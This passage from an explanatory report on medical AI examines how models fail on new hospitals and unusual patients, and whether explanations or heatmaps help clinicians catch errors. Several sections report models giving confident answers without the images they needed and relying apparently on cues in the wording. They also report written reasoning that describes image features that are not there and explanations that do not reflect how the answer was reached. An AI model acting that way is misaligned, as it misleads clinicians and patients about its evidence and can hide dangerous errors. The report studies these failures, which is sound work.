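Salaudeen and colleagues report that the label "no finding" applied to 39% of the selected X-rays and 38% of the full collection. If the new hospital had simply been quicker to call X-rays abnormal, and OODSelect had selected the disputed cases, "no finding" should have been much rarer in the selection. That makes the simplest version of the labeling explanation less likely. But the new hospital might count healed scars as findings and ignore slightly enlarged hearts that the others record, and the two differences could cancel out in the total. The comparison with the most often misclassified images does not rule this out either, because it tests for randomly wrong labels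 and not for a consistent difference in rules.

The tissue slides are some evidence against the labelling explanation, since the reversal was clear at one of the two hospitals and local custom presumably has less influence on whether a piece of tissue is judged to contain a tumour. For the X-rays, radiologists could settle the question by relabelling a sample of the selected images under a single set of rules. If the stronger models were right about most of them under the new labels, the hospital could ignore the downward trend. If they were still wrong, the hospital would have good reason to compare models on its own patients with lung-lining disease before buying the one that scored best where it was developed.

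## Do large language and multimodal models have the same weakness?

The chest X-ray models in the last section learned from four public collections, so the researchers could treat a fifth as a new hospital. Researchers can rarely do this with general models. A large language model learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing, and a multimodal model learns from images as well, but the companies that build them mostly do not disclose the data they used. If such a model misreads a scan from a small clinic, nobody outside the company can tell whether the scan was out-of-distribution or the training data contained hundreds like it. External validation is also less informative, because the test cases may have been on the internet for years and the model may have trained on them.

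Researchers therefore alter the input and check whether the answer changes as it should. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question should not change the answer, since their order is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Replacing a picture of one disease with a picture of another should change it. A model that fails either check may be relying on something other than the medical evidence, as the pneumonia models relied on the hospital.

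### Exam questions without their pictures

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a large set of these tests on models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Topol (2026), an American cardiologist, announced the publication and said of the models, "They're not ready."

In the study's preprint, the researchers first tested GPT-5 on medical journal questions with the images removed. Its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Clinicians who rated the question sets judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text, so the small drop on those questions is not very alarming.

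A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that the researchers judged impossible to answer without the picture. Each had five options, so guessing would get 20% right, or about 35 questions. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and still scored 37.7%, or 66 questions, without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about equally well.

That is too many to be luck, but it doesn't necessarily mean the models used a shortcut. If a question describes a 70-year-old smoker who is coughing up blood, lung cancer is a good guess even without the X-ray, and a doctor could make it from sound knowledge of how common each disease is. The models may also have seen the questions during training. MCML (2026), a German machine-learning institute, warns that once a medical exam is public, models simply learn to pass it. Testing doctors on the same 175 questions without the pictures would have provided a useful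 comparison.

It seems harder to defend the models answering at all when the picture was missing. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the group, often declined to choose, and scored 3.4% because the scoring gave no credit for declining. It therefore ranked last on accuracy, although its refusals would serve a patient better than GPT-5's guesses.

### Shuffled options, new options and swapped pictures

When the researchers shuffled the answer options on the same 175 questions, GPT-5's score without pictures fell by 5.7 points, or ten questions. They concluded that it had been relying partly on the position of the answers, but changes of this size could easily be due to chance. With the pictures included, the same shuffle raised GPT-5's score by eight questions, and nobody would conclude that shuffling helps a model read images.

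The researchers then replaced the wrong options, a few at a time, with other plausible ones. The right answer stayed on the list throughout.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without the picture | GPT-5 with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 66% |
| One | 33% | 70% |
| Two | 29% | 74% |
| Three | 24% | 86% |
| All four | 20% | 91% |

The left-hand scores fall steadily to chance, which the researchers took as evidence that GPT-5 had relied on shallow patterns in the wording. The fall also counts against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised the right answers would have kept choosing them, unless it recognised a question only with its original options. Perhaps GPT-5 had been ruling out options that did not fit the text, and could no longer do so once all the wrong options fitted equally well. A doctor without the picture would also score only 20%. The right-hand scores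 suggest that the new options were easy to reject with the picture, which GPT-5 was evidently able to use.

In the most informative test, the researchers kept the question and options but swapped the picture for one that supported a previously wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that used only the text would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero, so both models followed the new picture about half the time. On the other questions, they may have given an answer they associated with the text.

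However, the swapped pictures may have been harder to read, and the text still described the original patient. A careful doctor may also hesitate when the history suggests one disease and the picture another. GPT-4o's score rose slightly after the swap, from 36.7% to 41.7%, which is weak evidence that the new pictures were not much harder. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o did so badly on the original pictures that it had little accuracy to lose.

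### An X-ray that changes what a model reports in a photograph

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations, but a similar test of models from late 2026 suggests that conflicting evidence is still a problem. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make two photographs for each of 40 real chest X-rays, each compatible with a particular disease. One photograph showed an outward sign of the same disease, such as the crusted spots of chickenpox. The other showed the same person with something similar but unrelated, and usually harmless, such as ordinary acne. Doctors checked the images.

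The researchers showed each model the photograph, first alone and then beside the X-ray, and asked it to describe only what was visible in the photograph. The table gives the share of the 40 unrelated photographs in which a model reported a significant sign of disease that wasn't there.

| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
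| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

The increase for Gemini is four photographs and could be chance, but the increases for the other two are eight photographs each and probably are not. In the examples Banerjee and colleagues print, the new errors are all consistent with the X-ray. When GPT-6 Astra received only a photograph of a hand, it described pale yellow nail polish. When the photograph appeared beside an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, it described the same nails as discoloured, thickened and too curved, which are signs of a rare disease that also causes fluid around the lungs.

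Doctors routinely use one piece of evidence to interpret another, and this helped GPT-6 Astra when the images belonged together: adding a matching X-ray cut the share of photographs it described wrongly from 15% to 2.5%. When the photograph showed an unrelated finding, adding the X-ray raised that share from 40% to 57.5%. By these figures, adding the X-ray would reduce total errors if more than about 58% of patients had matching images. The true break-even point is probably lower, because the researchers chose unrelated findings that looked like signs of the disease, and most patients' unrelated findings would not.

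But this kind of error is bad for unusual patients. When someone has two unrelated conditions, the model's description makes both images seem to confirm a single disease, and a doctor who reads it will think there are two independent pieces of evidence when there is only one. No doctors took the test, so they might not have done better on the subtler photographs, though probably few would have mistaken nail polish for diseased nails because of an X-ray. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the descriptions.

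### Emergencies that nobody asked about

A narrow question can make a model leave out a finding it would otherwise report. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested four models on 64 radiology scenarios written as text. Each scenario included a small lump in the lung and a far more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the urgent finding in 53% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%, GPT-4o mini in 9% and GPT-4o in 8%.

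People also overlook things when concentrating on something else. Shin cites a well-known experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lumps failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added. But those radiologists had to spot the gorilla in an image, whereas the models were given a written description of the emergency. A doctor who had just read that a patient had a collapsed lung under pressure would surely mention it, whatever the question was.

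Across the study's seven models, the effect ranged from almost nothing to complete omission, and one leading model reliably reported the danger anyway. In a trial on 24 scenarios, asking a second model an open question about the same case restored every missing finding. The scenarios were artificial and language models did most of the grading, so the percentages may not carry over to real reports.

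### ChatGPT Health and the two missed emergencies

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health want to know whether to see a doctor, and how soon. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for such questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 invented patients in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote each case in two versions, one with measurements such as blood results and one without, and ran each version 16 times with small changes to the patient's race, sex and remarks, which produced 960 responses. Half the cases had a single right answer, agreed by three physicians.

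| Right advice | Patients | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 48% | 52% | – |

The tool did worst at the two ends of the scale. A journal reviewer suggested that extreme cases are rare in the training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added this to the paper as a possible explanation. If it is correct, the tool's errors on extreme cases are an example of brittleness.

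The evidence is more limited than it appears in the table, because the 52% underrating rate that made headlines comes from two patients. One had an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it underrated in 5 of 32. After the reviewers objected to the small number of emergencies, the team added four classic ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those responses. Across all six emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses.

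A stroke is at least as urgent as an asthma attack, so urgency itself can't explain why the tool failed. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy suggests that the tool handles textbook emergencies but does worse when the danger isn't obvious. This explanation seems more plausible, and would also be a form of brittleness. But two patients are not enough to establish it, and 16 slightly different versions of the same patient provide far less evidence than 16 different patients.

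Some of the errors at the other end of the scale are debatable. The tool told a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding to see a doctor in 31 of 32 responses, when the physicians' answer was to stay at home. Many doctors would probably have been just as cautious. Across cases at this end of the scale, the tool correctly advised staying at home in 66% of responses with measurements, but only 5% without them.

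### Remarks and test results that should not matter

In half the runs, the patient's message included a remark that might sway a listener, such as false reassurance about the symptoms. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without. The effect was mostly harmless, since only about three of the 480 borderline responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians thought acceptable. In clear-cut cases that needed prompt care, the remark made no significant difference. Neither did the patient's race or sex, although the test was too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

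ChatGPT Health can show a message offering crisis help to users who mention suicide, but test results affected whether it appeared. For one patient who had thought of a method, the message appeared in all 16 runs without blood results and in none of the 16 with them, though blood results have nothing to do with whether such a person needs help. The team tried five more suicidal patients and found no consistent rule. For one of them the message appeared more often when there were test results, and for the other four it never appeared. Across all seven suicidal patients in the study, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Neither an average over all users nor a test on a single well-chosen case would reveal this inconsistency.

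Models can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring details that do matter. TUN's *Why Most Medical AI Fails in Clinics* reports on a Harvard-led paper which argues that most medical AI fails to account for context, including the medical specialty, the place and the patient's daily life. This leads to contextual errors, where advice that would be reasonable for most people is wrong for a particular patient. Telling someone to see a specialist within two days is of little use if the nearest one is a day's travel away. In some of the ChatGPT Health runs, the patient mentioned difficulty getting care, which made no significant difference to the advice. The level of urgency shouldn't change, since a heart attack is no less urgent in a remote village. But a good doctor would change the plan, and the test can't show whether ChatGPT Health did so because it records only a letter from A to D.

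### The same patients with a different answer format

The ChatGPT Health test required the tool to answer with a single letter and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affected the result. They gave the 60 basic case descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying only the wording of the question and the form of the answer. With the original instructions, the models gave acceptable advice in 82% of responses, close to ChatGPT Health's 80% on the same descriptions. For the asthma and ketoacidosis patients, the results depended heavily on the format.

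| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

The models seem to give much worse advice in free text, which is how people normally use them. But the 50% figure partly reflects how the researchers scored the answers. When the patient with ketoacidosis had no test results, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models that scored the answers often recorded this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", because they were told to score only the main recommendation. A physician who reviewed a sample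 of the answers considered most of them safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, the answer format had the opposite effect. The researchers gave several models another asthma case 25 times with free-text answers and 25 times with lettered choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time in free text and never with lettered choices. GPT-5.2 recommended it 25 times in free text and four times with lettered choices. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

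Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the published failure rate depends on how the test was set up. That seems right, and it makes the 52% a poor estimate of how often people get dangerous advice. But it isn't entirely reassuring about the models. A doctor who recommends hospital in conversation would presumably choose the same option on a form. If Gemini's advice reverses when the answer format changes, the model is brittle in the sense used here, and a hospital would have this problem in practice if it built a triage tool that had such a model answer by letter.

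### Does the written reasoning match the answer?

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can write out reasons for its answer, but a doctor can use them to check the model's reasoning only if they accurately describe how it reached that answer. The *Nature Medicine* team reviewed the reasons by hand for some of their exam questions and found correct answers accompanied by descriptions of features that were not in the image. When a model first misread the image, its later reasoning often reinforced the mistake. On the NEJM questions, instructing models to reason step by step lowered accuracy for all except the small o4-mini.

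In the ovarian example at the start of this report, the model flagged Beth's cancer because of a sonographer's mark. A language model that did the same might add that her tumour has irregular solid areas, whether or not the image shows any, which would make her doctor more confident for no good reason. But a false description doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because it may have recognised the disease from the image and then described how the disease usually looks.

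An explanation can match a model's advice, sound sensible and still be wrong, and a patient would have no way to notice. In one example that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, ChatGPT Health told an asthma patient that being able to speak in full sentences was reassuring, and advised waiting. It gave too little weight to a blood test that showed raised carbon dioxide. The patient also had low oxygen and weak breathing, and the researchers read the combination as a sign that the lungs were about to fail. Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) reports that the tool described serious dangers in its explanations and then advised patients to wait, but the published examples are less contradictory than that.

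There is also some evidence that a model can take in the medical details of a case without using them to choose an answer letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite work on small models whose internal workings can be inspected. In these models, parts of the network that respond to medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter.

### What does 83% on very hard cases show?

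Medical AI has also had some remarkable successes. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case, ask for information and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. It was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

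Most of this ability comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the NEJM cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The same model lost more than 30 points when the *Nature Medicine* team swapped the pictures.

The two results are compatible. The NEJM publishes these cases because they are unusual, so the study is strong evidence against the idea that language models fail whenever a disease is rare. Their training data describes far more rare diseases than any one doctor will ever see. But success on these cases does not rule out brittleness. The physicians failed to diagnose nearly two-thirds of them, and a system can be excellent at what doctors find hard and still make mistakes that few doctors would. The comparison also left out the specialists and hospital teams who would normally handle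 such cases.

The patients in the study had unusual diseases, but their information reached the system in the usual way, after doctors had examined them, chosen the relevant findings and written them up in medical language. The NEJM cases are also published, so the models may have been trained on some of them. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers selected emergency patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded those admitted straight to intensive care. The test therefore probably left out confused patients who couldn't explain what was wrong and patients whose illness nobody ever identified.

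The simulation has another limit, which matters most for atypical patients. When the system asked for information that was not in the file, the program acting as the patient could make up an answer. If a patient with a common disease lacked one of its usual signs and no doctor had recorded this, the program would probably report the sign as present when asked, making the case look typical.

Some of the reference diagnoses were also wrong. Clinicians reviewed the diagnoses for 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13. If the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong as often, nearly one in five of the physicians' and the system's answers were graded against a wrong diagnosis.

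*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that results like these should be used to find promising systems, not to justify using them on patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The patients will describe their symptoms in their own words, and some will leave out important details.

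## Why does opacity make these failures harder to catch, and do explanations help?

Language models give reasons for their answers, though these don't always match how the model reached them. Most other medical AI gives only a label or a number. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, imagine an alert that gives a hospital patient a 73% risk of sepsis, although the patient has normal vital signs and no obvious infection. The right response depends on what produced the number, which the alert doesn't show. If the model has detected an early trend in the patient's pulse and breathing, the patient may need treatment at once. If the score only reflects that the patient takes similar medicines to people who had sepsis, the alert may mean very little.

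### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives three reasons why people may be unable to see how an algorithm reaches its output. A company may keep the algorithm secret, the people who use it may lack the training to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to understand.

Secrecy was part of the problem with Epic's first sepsis model. Researchers suspected that its scores reflected doctors' test orders, but as outsiders they could only infer this from the scores. Someone with full access to the model could probably have checked directly.

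Lack of expertise can make even a one-line formula opaque. An electrocardiogram machine measures the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover, and corrects it for heart rate. Mangalam and Kiyono point out that the various correction formulas give different answers and that doctors may not know which one their machine uses. If a man has a QT interval of 360 milliseconds and a heart rate of 100 beats per minute, Bazett's formula, which divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, gives 465. Fridericia's formula uses the cube root and gives 427. Doctors commonly consider anything above 450 too long in a man, so the choice of formula could decide whether he gets a certain drug.

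A deep network can remain opaque even to experts with full access to it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) notes that anyone can in principle follow every calculation from the input to the diagnosis. But the network relies on features that ordinary language cannot describe. One of the chest X-ray models discussed later in this section turns each image into 102,400 numbers shortly before its final answer, and nothing in its training makes any of them stand for something a radiologist would recognise.

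Zhang and Zhang expect regulation and education to help with secrecy and lack of expertise, but they consider complexity inherent to machine learning. That may be right about deep networks that interpret images, but it is too pessimistic about models that use patient records, because people can read some of those models.

### Why a bare answer is hard to question

Beth and Dora, two of the invented ovarian patients from the start of this report, show how opacity hides both kinds of failure. The model flagged Beth's cancer because a sonographer had marked it with crosses. Her result might read "cancer: 85%", just as it would if the model had detected the irregular solid areas in her tumour. A biopsy then confirms the cancer, and her doctor trusts the model a little more.

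Nobody had marked Dora's cancer with crosses, so the model might report "cancer: 4%". Her doctor would immediately reject a colleague's opinion that it was "probably benign, because nobody has marked it", but can't see the same bad reasoning behind the model's result, because the result is only a number.

Dora's doctor can still examine the scan, but a wrong answer from a trusted machine can change what a doctor sees in it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Accuracy fell even though these were specialists who could see the mammograms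 themselves. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures may not carry over to a real hospital.

Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department using an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system estimates a 76% chance that a patient with chest pain has condition A but doesn't explain why. The symptoms fit well enough, so she starts the treatment for A. The patient has condition E, one of eight unlikely diagnoses with a combined chance of 11%, and the treatment is dangerous for people with E. If the system had explained why it ranked A first, she might have noticed that the reason did not apply to this patient.

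### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a fixed weight. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

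The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they survived more often than average. But asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous without that treatment. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny these patients the care that had made it true. Tests on held-out patients could not have revealed the danger, because those with asthma had usually received intensive care too, and the rule made predictions about them more accurate.

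The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but decided not to use the networks on real patients because they worried that there might be other dangerous patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma was protective, because the researchers could correct that mistake by changing a single weight.

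Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate kind of readable model. It draws a graph for each factor, such as age or temperature, showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score. It also has a few charts for pairs of factors that interact. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability:

probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total score))

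An average patient's total is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, raising the risk to at least about 23%. The model was readable without being less accurate, at least on these data. Its AUROC on 14,199 patients was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 for logistic regression and the 0.846 for a random forest, a more complex method that is hard to read.

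The new model's graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk. They showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also received earlier or more intensive treatment. According to a conference talk on the work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed because the rule-based method had found no rules about them. This justified the researchers' caution, and it means that a readable model is an imperfect guide to an opaque one trained on the same data, since each may learn something the other does not.

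Even when a model is readable, people need to know what to look for to catch its errors. The asthma graph stood out because any doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. The same model showed the risk of death jumping at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess whether those jumps reflected retirement, the way doctors treat the very old, or an accident of the data. Another of their models, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, uses 3,956 features, too many for anyone to check carefully. The approach also depends on each feature meaning something on its own, so a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how one pixel affects the risk of pneumonia.

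### How a saliency map is made

For images, developers usually offer a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the output. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested three common ways to make these maps.

**Grad-CAM** uses a late stage of the network, where the image has been reduced to a coarse grid. In one network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the grid is 10 by 10 squares, and each square has 1,024 numbers that measure how strongly different learned patterns appear there. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if that pattern became slightly stronger. It then calculates a square's heat by multiplying the strength of each pattern there by its weight and adding the results. For example, if a square contains two patterns with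 strengths of 3 and 1, and their weights are 2 and −1, its heat is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the original image.

**LIME** uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches, blacks out random combinations of them and records the network's score each time. Chapagai and colleagues did this 1,000 times per image. LIME then fits a simple model that gives each patch a weight, which is high if the score tends to fall when that patch is blacked out.

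**SHAP** takes the difference between the network's output for an image and its average output for a set of comparison images, and divides it among the pixels. An exact division would require testing every combination of pixels, so researchers estimate it. Chapagai and colleagues blended each X-ray with others from a set of 50 and measured how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel.

All these methods show where the influential pixels are, but that may not be enough to tell what the network detected there. Highlighting over the right lung could mean that the network detected pneumonia, a chest drain or the image texture of a particular scanner.

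### Can a heatmap warn that a result is wrong?

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on the NIH chest X-rays. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which builds up features from small neighbouring areas of the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and relates each square to all the others. The researchers tested both on 21,834 X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to 12 possible findings per X-ray, each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

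Both networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new hospitals. DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings labelled at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those the researchers could assess in Hanoi, where the labels were probably more accurate. But the decision thresholds chosen at the NIH transferred badly. In the collapse in sensitivity mentioned earlier, DenseNet-121 caught one of 121 edema cases at Stanford, even though its AUROC for edema there was 0.83.

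The researchers first checked whether the heatmaps pointed to the right place, using 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had outlined. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked one point for each finding, 88.8% of their points fell inside the outline. Results varied widely between diseases. DenseNet-121's maps located 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, which are large targets, but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi.

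A hospital has no such outlines for its new patients, so the researchers needed a measure that a computer could calculate without outlines. They divided the share of a map's heat that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6. If the heat is spread evenly over the image, the result is 1. A network that relied on text in the corner should get a low value.

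They then calculated how often a correct flag had a higher value than a wrong one. They did the same for the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold. As with an ordinary AUROC, 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121.

| Measure used to separate correct flags from wrong ones | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
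| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

The heatmap was no better than chance at identifying errors at the NIH and Stanford. In Hanoi it was somewhat useful, but less so than the model's confidence. For the transformer, the heatmap scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site. Even confidence is only a modest guide to errors, and the next section covers warnings based on it.

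The heatmap measure is weak alone but could still add to better measures, so the researchers used NIH patients to build an error detector from the network's confidence and how consistent its answer was when they flipped the X-ray left to right. Adding the heatmap measure did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site, and the results rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011. In Hanoi, it lowered the AUROC of DenseNet-121's detector by 0.023.

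The detector got worse because the relationship between heatmap concentration and errors reversed. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence and consistency, those with heat more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector treated concentrated heat as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated heat were more likely to be right. DenseNet-121's LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

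Much of the difference between the NIH and Hanoi results probably came from a different mix of diseases. Suppose that flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps and flags for pneumonia never do. Concentrated maps will then go with correct answers at a hospital where the heart flags are mostly right and the pneumonia flags mostly wrong, and with errors at a hospital where the opposite is true. The map wouldn't help a doctor at either hospital decide whether a particular pneumonia flag was right. The results fit this account fairly well, because when the researchers examined each finding separately, the typical value for DenseNet-121 was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

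Grad-CAM also has a mathematical limitation in networks like DenseNet-121. Before the method removes the negative values, the heat in all the squares adds up to the network's score for the diagnosis, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map is therefore that score spread over the image, not an independent check on it. The location of the heat usually doesn't expose a confident false alarm either, because the alarm tends to come from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the heat falls there just as it would for a real case.

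The heatmaps did help in one situation, when the researchers rebuilt the detector using labelled patients from Stanford. Adding the heatmap measure then raised the detector's score for finding diseases the networks had missed by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. But a hospital with enough labelled patients to do this could instead use them to correct its thresholds, which Chapagai and colleagues consider a better use. At Stanford, correcting the thresholds might have caught many of the 120 missed cases of edema.

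The study is strong evidence against one kind of automatic check, but it doesn't settle whether heatmaps are useful to people. The researchers tested classifiers they had trained themselves, and commercial products may behave differently. The Stanford set had only 16 collapsed lungs and 10 lung lesions. The researchers also reduced each map to a single number, which would not reveal some of the shortcuts in this report. A chest drain lies within the chest, so a network that relied on drains would get a good value. A radiologist who saw that the heatmap highlighted the drain might realise what was wrong, but no radiologists examined the maps in this study.

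### Do clinicians notice what a heatmap shows?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with sudden breathing failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heatmaps.

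| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. This should have made the bias fairly easy to spot, but clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did much worse than they had with no AI.

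The heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the heatmaps might have undone more than half of the harm. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, therefore go too far when they say the explanations recovered none of the loss. They also mention that two-thirds of the participants did not know a model could be biased in this way. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts has little reason to see heat on the bones as a warning, so training might improve the result, but that would need a separate test.

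Heatmaps also add little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant and may have come partly from seeing the scans a third time. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. People can evidently like an explanation that does little for their accuracy, which could make a wrong prediction more persuasive.

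### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Developers have more time than doctors to study a model before anyone uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They wanted to find out whether explanations would reveal this.

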